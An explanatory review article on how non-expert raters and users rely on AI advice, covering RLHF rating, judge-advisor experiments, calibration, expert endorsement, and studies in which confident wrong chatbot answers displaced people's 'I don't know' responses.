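# How non-expert raters use AI confidence and expert endorsement to judge unfamiliar work

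## What a rater does and how reliance is measured

Companies that build AI systems, and the people who use them, depend on human judgments about whether a system's answers are good. A person who makes such a judgment is a *rater*. Raters must often approve or reject an answer they could not have produced, such as a proof, a diagnosis or code from a field they never studied. When they can't judge much from the content, they turn to other signs, such as how certain the answer sounds or who endorses it. Much of the research on AI borrows its methods from psychologists, who were studying how people take advice long before chatbots existed.

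Ratings shape chatbots during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the chatbot until its responses score well with that model. According to *What is RLHF*, a guide from the data-labelling company Toloka, OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If such raters approve convincing errors, training rewards the chatbot for making them. It is hard to know how much of this work people still do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with its full human preference data and collection methods, and that many new projects use feedback from AI models instead. The people who do the work are often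 well educated. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Such a rater may be an expert for one task and a non-expert for the next.

Researchers also use ratings to evaluate finished systems. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or quantitative social scientists scored the output of 280 runs of AI-assisted research without knowing which version of the system had produced it. Their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even specialists with a shared rubric differed a fair amount.

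Everyday checking is the least formal kind of rating. For example, someone might read a chatbot's summary of a lease to decide whether to sign, or watch over an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only an agent's outputs will miss errors, and that they need to supervise it while it works.

*Scalable oversight* is research on how to let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the field's two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A non-expert rater faces the same problem on a smaller scale. *Comprehension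 Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

### Trust, reliance and cues

*Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting or approving the AI's answer, while *trust* is an attitude towards the system. The two often go together, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A clerk with forty answers to check before lunch may approve several that she doubts, and someone who trusts the system may still reject its answer when a lot of money is at stake.

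Some researchers do not separate trust from reliance. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats how far people move towards advice as a behavioural measure of trust. This is convenient, but it cannot show whether people who report high trust rely more on advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that questionnaires about trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the right answers. For example, a person can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

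*Over-reliance* means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting answers that are right. Over-reliance does most harm where the rater would have done better alone. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add that people usually over-rely without intending to hand over responsibility.

A *cue* is a sign of quality other than the content of the answer, such as stated confidence, a source label or a track record. One such cue is *endorsement*, a signal that a person or body with expertise approves an answer or the system that produced it. *Cue validity* is how strongly a cue is associated with correctness. If confident-sounding answers are right 90% of the time and hesitant ones 60%, confidence is a valid cue. If both are right 75% of the time, its validity is zero, even if raters find it persuasive.

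Cues matter most on an *unfamiliar task*, where the rater's own knowledge is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. A cue's validity is also hard to learn on such a task, because the rater needs *ground-truth feedback*, which means being told the correct answer after making a judgment. Experimenters can provide this feedback, but a person checking a chatbot's legal advice may never get it.

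*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being correct. A calibrated adviser who says "80% sure" is right eight times in ten. Researchers also use the word for the match between how much people trust a system and how much trust it deserves. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of trust. A rater's reliance can be calibrated even if she has no discrimination. Suppose she knows that a system is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, so she accepts a random 80% of its answers and picks the other option for the rest. Her level of reliance matches the system's accuracy, but she is right only 68% of the time, whereas she would have been right 80% of the time if she had accepted every answer.

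### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of the experiments follow a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a typical trial with an AI as the adviser. Participants read a profile of a person, chose between two predictions about that person, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features it had highlighted to prove that they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again. Because the experimenter has the first answer, they can see any change.

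For questions with discrete options, the usual measure is the *switch rate*, the share of initial disagreements in which the judge moves to the adviser's answer. If they disagree on 20 of 50 questions and the judge switches on 8, the switch rate is 40%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports the *agreement fraction*, the share of all questions on which the judge's final answer matches the adviser's. Here it would be 38 out of 50, or 76%, which overstates reliance because the judge had reached the same answer unaided on 30 of those questions.

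Switch rates can show whether people respond to an adviser's quality. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) compared AI advisers of low, medium and high quality in a lie detection experiment. Participants who did not know the advisers' quality switched equally often for all three. Compared with them, participants who knew the quality switched less often for the two weaker advisers and about as often for the best one.

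Where the answer is a number, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A judge who first values a car at 10,000 euros, is advised that it is worth 14,000 and settles on 11,200 has moved 1,200 of the 4,000 euros toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it fully. When the advice is close to the first estimate, even a small revision can produce a very large ratio. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this in a common way, by dropping trials with a gap below five units and limiting ratios to the range from 0 to 1. After these adjustments, its participants gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI's forecasts and 0.44 to a human expert's.

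The car example is close to typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual adjustment at around 30%, and pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants to see what changes it. It takes 50% as the rational figure, because the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either. That figure suits an adviser about as good as the judge, and a much better adviser deserves more weight. Only the description of the adviser made a distinct difference to the overall weight. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one.

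Neither measure takes into account whether the advice was right. A judge who moves halfway towards a wrong number scores the same as one who moves halfway towards a right one. Some researchers therefore measure two kinds of disagreement separately. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the judge switched to the AI's answer when the judge began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the judge kept the original answer when the judge began right and the AI was wrong.

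The judge-advisor design fits some raters better than others. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before the advice, 20 used novices, and 7 simulated the AI. At work, people seldom write down an independent answer first, and as Schoeffer and colleagues note, those who do may stick to it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that most of these studies tested models that output a single label, while a conversation with a chatbot has no clear point at which the advice is given, and the chatbot's answers can be partly right. A rater on an unfamiliar task would often have only a guess as a first answer, or none at all. An experimenter can still count how often the rater accepts the AI's right answers and how often the rater accepts its wrong ones.

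### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. A rater accepts 95% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the rater is correct on 76 + 5 = 81 questions. That is one more than by always deferring to the AI, even though the rater accepted 15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers.

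A second rater, on the same questions, accepts 80% of the right answers and only 15% of the wrong ones.

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 17 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 81% |

Raters A and B are both 81% accurate, but Rater A accepts five times as many wrong answers, and Rater B rejects four times as many right ones. Which rater is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff, or that Rater B is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differ by 20 percentage points for Rater A and 65 for Rater B.

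Schoeffer and colleagues show that people who rely on an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. If the AI is right on 7 questions out of 10, a person who accepts 7 of its answers can score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 they accept. Someone who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would average 58%. When the AI is right more than half the time, such a person becomes more accurate by accepting more answers, and an experimenter who looked only at accuracy could mistake this for better judgment.

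In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars, none of them dealers or appraisers, whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. The participants received advice from GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded. The advice was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. Participants' accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, so showing more appeared to help.

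Split by whether the AI was right, the result looks different. Acceptance of right advice was 67.8% in the first group and 77.4% in the second, but the rate at which people overrode wrong advice was lower in the second group, 35.4% against 43.8%. The gap between accepting right and wrong advice was therefore about 12 points in the one group and 13 in the other. People had become more willing to accept, and hardly better at choosing what to accept. (The difference in overriding across all four groups in the study was too small to rule out chance. The specific effect of showing separate verdicts, a fall from 41.9% to 35.8%, did pass the usual test.)

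Mishra and colleagues also arranged the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, but seeing it still made participants more likely to accept. Every group scored below the 75% it would have got by accepting everything, so more reliance improved participants' accuracy, though it made them less useful for catching errors.

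### How far a rater should move

To say that people rely too much or too little, we need to know how much a sensible person would rely. If two pieces of evidence are independent, a sensible person would multiply their odds. Suppose a rater choosing between options X and Y is 60% sure of X, and a calibrated AI is 80% sure of Y. The rater's odds in favour of Y are 40 to 60, or 2/3, and the AI's are 80 to 20, or 4. Their product is 8/3, which gives Y a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. The rater should therefore accept the AI's answer, but expect it to be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

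The calculation assumes that both options were equally likely at the start and that both confidence figures are calibrated. Whether a chatbot's figure is calibrated is an empirical question, and the answer can change what the rater should conclude. If an AI that claims 80% is right only 60% of the time in such cases, its odds are 3/2, the product is 1, and the rater should be undecided.

It also assumes that the rater and the AI make errors independently, which they may not if both have absorbed the same popular misconception or read the same misleading source. In the extreme case, the AI's 80% already accounts for everything the rater knows, so the rater's opinion adds nothing and the right figure is 80%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) reviews work showing that combining a person's predictions with those of a more accurate AI can still help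 if the gap in accuracy is not too wide. The less correlated their predictions are, the wider that gap can be.

On a wholly unfamiliar task, the rater's own confidence should be near 50%, which means odds of about 1. Multiplying the AI's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so under the benchmark, the rater should defer to the AI and adopt its 80%. The rater would have reason to treat one 80% answer differently from another only if some cue had validity beyond the AI's stated confidence.

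A rater who follows this rule will still accept some wrong answers, and the ordinary definition counts each one as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging people by hindsight. Their standard is how often an ideal reasoner with the same information would choose the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. They divide the person's shortfall into a loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and a loss from following it on the wrong questions, which is a failure of discrimination.

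Guo and colleagues applied this to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had blamed over-reliance for the failure of explanations to help. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a warning that made participants equally more sceptical of every answer would have recovered almost none of it. Their main estimate of how well an ideal reasoner would do is generous, since it assumes the answers in the sample represent all answers exactly, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

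## The case that people use trust cues sensibly

A rater who cannot check an answer can still do better than accepting everything if some cue appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right, sounding certain on 56 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. If a rater accepts every answer that sounds certain and chooses the other option for the rest, she will be correct on 56 + 24 = 80 questions, compared with 70 if she always defers to the AI. She will accept 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which is good discrimination for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

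On the most favourable account of raters, it is rational to use cues when you can't check a claim, and people give each cue roughly as much weight as its validity justifies. *Trust is a two-way street* notes that people who don't know how accurate a piece of advice is judge it by things like the adviser's expertise and confidence. Using those cues is sensible if experts are right more often than novices and confident advisers are right more often than hesitant ones.

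### Which evidence a novice can use

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can be justified in believing one expert over another when the two disagree. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have grounds to think those reasons are good. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

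Arguments are the hardest cue for a novice to use. Many of an expert's premises are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true, and the novice is also badly placed to judge whether they support the conclusion. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the novice has some indirect reason to think that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are even weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. A chatbot replies this way on almost any subject, so the speed and smoothness of its replies should carry even less weight.

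Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. How far an expert's belief should move the novice depends on how likely the expert would be to hold it if it were true, divided by how likely the expert would be to hold it if it were false. Say that expert X believes 80% of the true claims in a field and 20% of the false ones. The ratio is 4, so a novice who began undecided should become 80% confident. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again by

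P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is false)

If Y is as reliable as X and worked independently, this ratio is also 4, and the novice's confidence should rise to 94%. If Y just copies X, both probabilities are 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. The novice should also stay at 80% if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement should raise the novice's confidence when Y could have caught X's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasons. A rater who consults a second chatbot faces the same problem if both systems learned from the same web pages.

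Credentials have a similar weakness, since they depend on agreement with whoever awarded them. Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But a bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot.

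Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it works again. Since most such problems have a huge number of possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. A novice can also extend some trust to the people whom a proven expert trained. But novices seldom have track records available, and jurors can't go and collect them during a trial, so Goldman calls the outcome "decidedly mixed".

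A novice who cannot follow the arguments therefore still has most of the list. But much of what remains is evidence about the adviser rather than the answer. A system's credentials, its developer's interests and its overall track record are the same for every answer it gives. They can help a rater choose between two systems or decide how much to rely on one in general, but they can't separate a system's right answers from its wrong ones. For that, the rater needs evidence that varies from answer to answer, such as independent agreement or a track record for each type of question. Using the evidence also takes some knowledge. A person who has never heard of two competing professional bodies may not know which one's approval counts as evidence.

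### How people learn an adviser's quality

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, reports that better advisers had more influence than worse ones even when participants received no feedback, and especially when they did. Participants formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

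People also seem to take their own knowledge into account when they weigh advice. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 events, then showed them other students' estimates without giving the correct answers. The students moved 27% of the way towards the advice on average, and those who knew more moved less. This is sensible because a knowledgeable person's first estimate deserves more weight. In *Context of advice*, Gino and Moore (2007) found that people guessing someone's weight from a photograph took more advice when the photograph was blurred. Yonah and Kessler (2021) asked people which way a set of moving dots was heading. Participants were more willing to take advice when the dots had no overall direction, and therefore no correct answer, than in conditions where participants were right about two-thirds of the time.

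This evidence supports the modest claim that people respond to quality in the right direction, but it doesn't show that they respond by the right amount. Yaniv says that participants in the 2000 studies gave too little weight to both good and poor advice. People also sometimes give advice too much weight. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told participants that some estimates came from a random number generator, yet those estimates influenced them about as much as advice from people who weren't labelled as highly expert.

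### Whether to move, and how far

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) splits the use of advice into two steps. A person first decides whether to use the advice at all (*activation*), then how far to move toward it (*integration*). Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) propose a similar model, in which people decline advice, adopt it or compromise. An average weight on advice of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward it, or that three people in ten adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. The two-step model can distinguish these cases.

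The researchers recruited over 1,100 crowdworkers, 436 of them for the main experiments. Each participant answered 32 two-option questions of one type by moving a slider between the options, then saw advice and could move the slider again. Half of the participants believed the advice came from an AI, and the rest believed it came from a person. Both groups saw the same advice, which the researchers had made without AI by averaging the answers of about 50 earlier participants and sometimes shifting the result. They told everyone that the adviser was 80% accurate and gave no feedback on individual questions. A participant counted as "activated" if, after seeing the advice, they moved the slider by at least the width of its knob (3.5% of the scale).

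| Task | Which adviser participants expected to be better | Answers changed, "AI" advice | Answers changed, "human" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Recognising US cities | AI | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Guessing income | AI | 47.5% | 41.8% |
| Spotting sarcasm | People | 34.0% | 39.8% |

On each task, participants used advice more often when it was labelled as coming from the source they expected to be better. Once they decided to change an answer, the label made no detectable difference to how far they moved. Their own confidence mattered more than the adviser's. An increase of one standard deviation in a participant's confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they changed it by about 44%, while the same increase in the advice's confidence raised those odds by about 24%.

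This looks like sensible behaviour. People consulted the adviser they thought more competent, mainly when they were unsure. But the weight they gave the advice depended on their beliefs about the label, and the label did not indicate better advice, because the advice was identical. Both groups had also been told that their adviser was 80% accurate. When Vodrahalli and colleagues changed the stated accuracy in the painting task to 65% or 95%, the effect of prior belief vanished in one group and reversed in the other, so the effect may not be very stable.

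Advice improved accuracy on every task. The largest gain was on paintings, where advice labelled as AI added 11.8 percentage points to a starting accuracy of 65.7%, and the same advice labelled as human added 7.1 points. These gains don't show that participants could tell good advice from bad, because the advice was right more often than they were.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who looked at photographs of skin lesions and decided whether each needed a biopsy. This time the advice did come from an AI, a ResNet-18 image classifier that was already several years old. It was right in 83.3% of cases. The dermatologists changed just under 30% of their answers whichever label they saw, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%. Those with more years in practice changed their answers less often.

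### The noisy-image experiment

The best evidence that people can override an AI at the right moments comes from Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*. They asked 132 crowdworkers to sort 256 photographs, with eight levels of distortion from none to severe, into 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and truck. Participants had AI help on 192 photographs and worked alone on the other 64. The AI was VGG-19, an image-recognition network from 2014 that is far weaker than the systems of late 2026. The researchers trained three versions, one less accurate than people at this task, one about as accurate and one more accurate, and assigned 44 participants to each.

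Participants saw the AI's advice next to the photograph from the start, before giving any answer of their own. A grid showed all 16 categories, with darker green for those the network gave a higher probability. A confident prediction appeared as a single dark square and an uncertain one as several pale squares. Participants chose a category, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then saw the correct answer.

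Tejeda Lemus and colleagues compared the results with two benchmarks. One was the accuracy participants would have reached by always accepting the network's top choice. The other was an upper bound that counts a photograph as correct if either the person or the network would have got it right alone. For example, if a person gets 70% of photographs right and the network gets half of the remaining 30% right, the bound is 85%. Nobody could reliably reach this bound, because they would have to know which of the two was right each time.

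With all three networks, participants came close to the bound and were more accurate than they were without help. They also outperformed the weakest network, which they could not have done by accepting all its answers. With the two better networks, their accuracy was closer to the network's own, so overall accuracy is weaker evidence that they were selective. But when participants' confidence was low, they were still far more accurate than they would have been by always accepting the network's answer. The display may have made this easier. If the network's confidence was split between several categories, someone who could make out a wheel in the noise could rule most of them out.

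The researchers give three reasons for this success. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they can trust their own eyes. Rating their confidence made participants consider how good their evidence was. Feedback after every photograph let them learn when the network was reliable. The researchers caution that the stakes were low and that people often can't get immediate feedback outside a laboratory. Their entry test made familiarity even more important, because it admitted only people who had correctly classified four out of five noisy images without help.

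### What depends on familiarity

The experiment combined familiar objects, confidence ratings and feedback, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Familiarity probably matters most for judging how confident to be. A person who can't make out the object in a distorted photograph knows it, but a legal answer that leaves out an important exception may look complete to someone who has never heard of the exception. Such a rater might be unsure about every answer, or confident about the wrong ones. Either way, she can't use her own confidence as a guide, and that was the cue with the larger effect in the experiments of Vodrahalli and colleagues.

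Other parts of the case apply even when raters do not know the subject. Someone who knows nothing about chest X-rays could still learn from feedback that a system's confident readings are usually right. Even without feedback, she could use the system's stated confidence if she had good reason to think it was calibrated. Track records work the same way, as long as someone can eventually establish the correct answers.

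Steyvers and Kumar conclude from a review of experiments that people who make many decisions with an AI and learn the outcomes can come close to the best possible strategy for relying on it. They add that people without feedback can sometimes adjust their reliance by judging the AI on questions they are confident they can answer, though this helps little when a rater has no such questions. They also warn that simple laboratory tasks may take little learning, while people using a complex industrial or military system may not understand it and may fall back on relying on it indiscriminately.

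## The case that cues take the place of checking

In the favourable account of raters, indiscriminate reliance is the exception, but in a less favourable account it is the norm, at least on unfamiliar tasks. On this second view, a fluent, confident answer adds to a rater's evidence and also stops her looking for reasons to doubt it. For example, someone who reads a smooth explanation of a tax rule stops wondering whether the rule has exceptions, and would stop just as soon if the explanation were wrong.

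If people weigh cues by their validity, they should accept right answers much more often than wrong ones whenever a valid cue is available. If they use a cue instead of checking, they should accept both at similar rates and feel about equally sure of both.

### Two routes to persuasion

In earlier experiments, an expert source sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes had no effect and sometimes backfired. To try to explain these conflicting results, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) proposed a general theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, in which messages change people's minds by two routes. On the *central route*, people examine the arguments and compare them with what they already know. On the *peripheral route*, they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The routes are two ends of a continuum. People move towards the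 peripheral end, where cues count for more, when they lack the motivation or the ability to think the message through.

The main concern with raters is their ability to evaluate the work. Petty and Cacioppo write that even a highly motivated person who lacks this ability may be "forced to rely on simple cues such as source credibility". They compare this to a student who takes a multiple-choice exam without knowing the material. He may read every question and think hard, but his effort goes into cues about tests in general, such as the idea that the answer is seldom "a".

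The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. People who expected to discuss the topic afterwards changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were influenced by the communicator's likability instead. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) say that careful thinking requires enough knowledge and time as well as motivation. The experiment varied people's motivation but not their ability, so it does not show what happens when a rater cares about the answer but can't evaluate it.

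Even a rater who tries to check the work may be influenced by its source. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) found that when a task was important and the message was ambiguous, the source's credibility affected people's attitudes partly by making their thoughts about the content more or less favourable. Many technical arguments are probably ambiguous to a non-expert. If she has heard that a system is good at mathematics, she may judge a step to be sound when she only half understands it.

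Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists two main criticisms of the two-route theory: it is flexible enough to be hard to falsify, and a rival theory, the unimodel, explains the same results with a single process that handles both easy and hard information. This dispute matters little for raters, because both theories suggest that an expert's name, which is easier to take in than a proof, will have more influence on someone with little ability to follow the proof.

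A bigger limitation is that these experiments measured changes of opinion, and Petty and Cacioppo say that opinions cannot be correct in any absolute sense. The experiments therefore show that cues can replace arguments, but not that this makes people less accurate. Goldman would often recommend relying on a source's credibility when you can't follow its arguments.

### Confidence, automation and machines

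The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. It works fairly well among people who know each other, because someone who is often confident and wrong tends to lose credibility, but it works badly with a chatbot that sounds equally confident whether or not it has the relevant information.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked Step 3.5 Flash, a StepFun model, what vehicle the character Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota Aygo. At different times, the model answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo Giulia Quadrifoglio and a 1960 Fiat 600 Multipla, each time without hedging. Anyone who saw all three answers would know that something was wrong, but a person who sees only one gets a make and model, which sounds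 like a detail you'd have to know.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated aids and to check them less as trust grows. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a rater approves faulty code because an automated reviewer raised no objection. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that making people accountable for their accuracy reduces such errors. This suggests that the bias depends at least partly on how much effort people make.

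The *machine heuristic* is the belief that machines are more objective or reliable than people. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, say it is prominent among some groups of users. They also describe an "explainability heuristic", in which people treat a system's ability to explain itself as a sign that it is capable, without thinking about the explanation's content.

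Liao and Sundar think such a shortcut can be well founded in one setting and not in another. For example, people tend to think an AI is capable if it agrees with them. Agreement may be an acceptable guide for an expert, whose own judgment is usually good, but it is a poor one for a novice. The machine heuristic also seems to depend on the subject, since in experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues the AI label helped with paintings but not with sarcasm.

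A chatbot can trigger all of these habits at once, so an experiment that compares people with and without access to a chatbot can show the combined effect of the habits, but not which of them caused it.

### Five experiments with wrong advice

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues reported five such experiments, with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details they expected to be largely absent from online text, so that Step 3.5 Flash would get them wrong.

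In each study, some participants had access to the model's advice and the rest did not. Participants in Study 1a queried the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. In the later studies, the researchers showed one of three recorded replies to each question, chosen at random. Participants had to ask for the advice in the first four studies, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants also gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

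| Study | People | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% → 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% → 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
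| | | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped saying "I don't know" and gave wrong answers instead. In Study 3, among participants with no money at stake, wrong answers rose from about 40% of all responses to almost 90%. Across the last three studies, accuracy with no money at stake fell from 27.5% without advice to 9.2% with it, so participants must have given up some answers that they would have got right alone.

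Copying every reply would have produced a similar score, between 6% and 11%. By the researchers' answer key, one of the 18 recorded replies was right (that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green) and another was partly right.

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Only participants in Study 2 rated it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it when money was at stake.

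The payment rule makes it possible to say when declining was the better choice. If someone's probability of being right is *p*, her expected gain in cents from answering is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is positive only if *p* is above 50%. At the rates in Study 3, a participant without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and a participant with AI would lose about 36.

Financial incentives helped somewhat. In Study 3, participants who could get advice asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without. Those with money at stake also declined more often and gave more correct answers, but they still did worse than participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three studies. Since the advice was the same with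 and without money, the participants who improved must have remembered, guessed or looked up better answers. The researchers did not record whether anyone used other sources.

The setting may account for part of the effect. People who find an AI tool built into a survey might assume they are supposed to use it, and a wrong answer about a film does no harm. The choice of model matters too. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but answered most of the others correctly, and newer models have since replaced those models. The experiments therefore measure what people do with wrong advice, but not how often they now receive it.

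### Wrong advice on easier and harder tasks

An earlier experiment gave participants a mix of right and wrong advice. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. The advice came from two image-recognition networks far more limited than the systems of late 2026. Without advice, participants were right on 58.7% of the animal questions and 71.9% of the crowd questions.

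Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 36 percentage points on both tasks. People usually take more advice when a task is hard, and participants rejected wrong advice more often on the crowds, the easier task (35.4% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the animals). They lost as much accuracy there because they also had more right answers to lose. Right advice raised accuracy to about 90% on both tasks.

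Across all the tasks, participants rejected 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the right ones. They could distinguish between them somewhat, but they still followed more than 70% of the wrong advice. Suresh and colleagues also offered videos about the networks' training data, design, accuracy and individual predictions. People who watched them accepted more advice, right or wrong. Participants with the highest scores on a test of mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong advice better than most of the others, but still generally followed it.

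### What if the advice were mostly right?

One objection to both sets of experiments is that the researchers picked the errors. In the study by Suresh and colleagues, half of the recommendations were wrong by design, although the networks' natural accuracy was between 72% and 93%, depending on the type of image. If the advice had been right 80% of the time and participants had responded to right and wrong advice just as they did, they would have scored about 77% on the animals and 79% on the crowds. Those scores are well above what they managed alone, so behaviour that looks like a failure when half the advice is wrong would have helped them overall.

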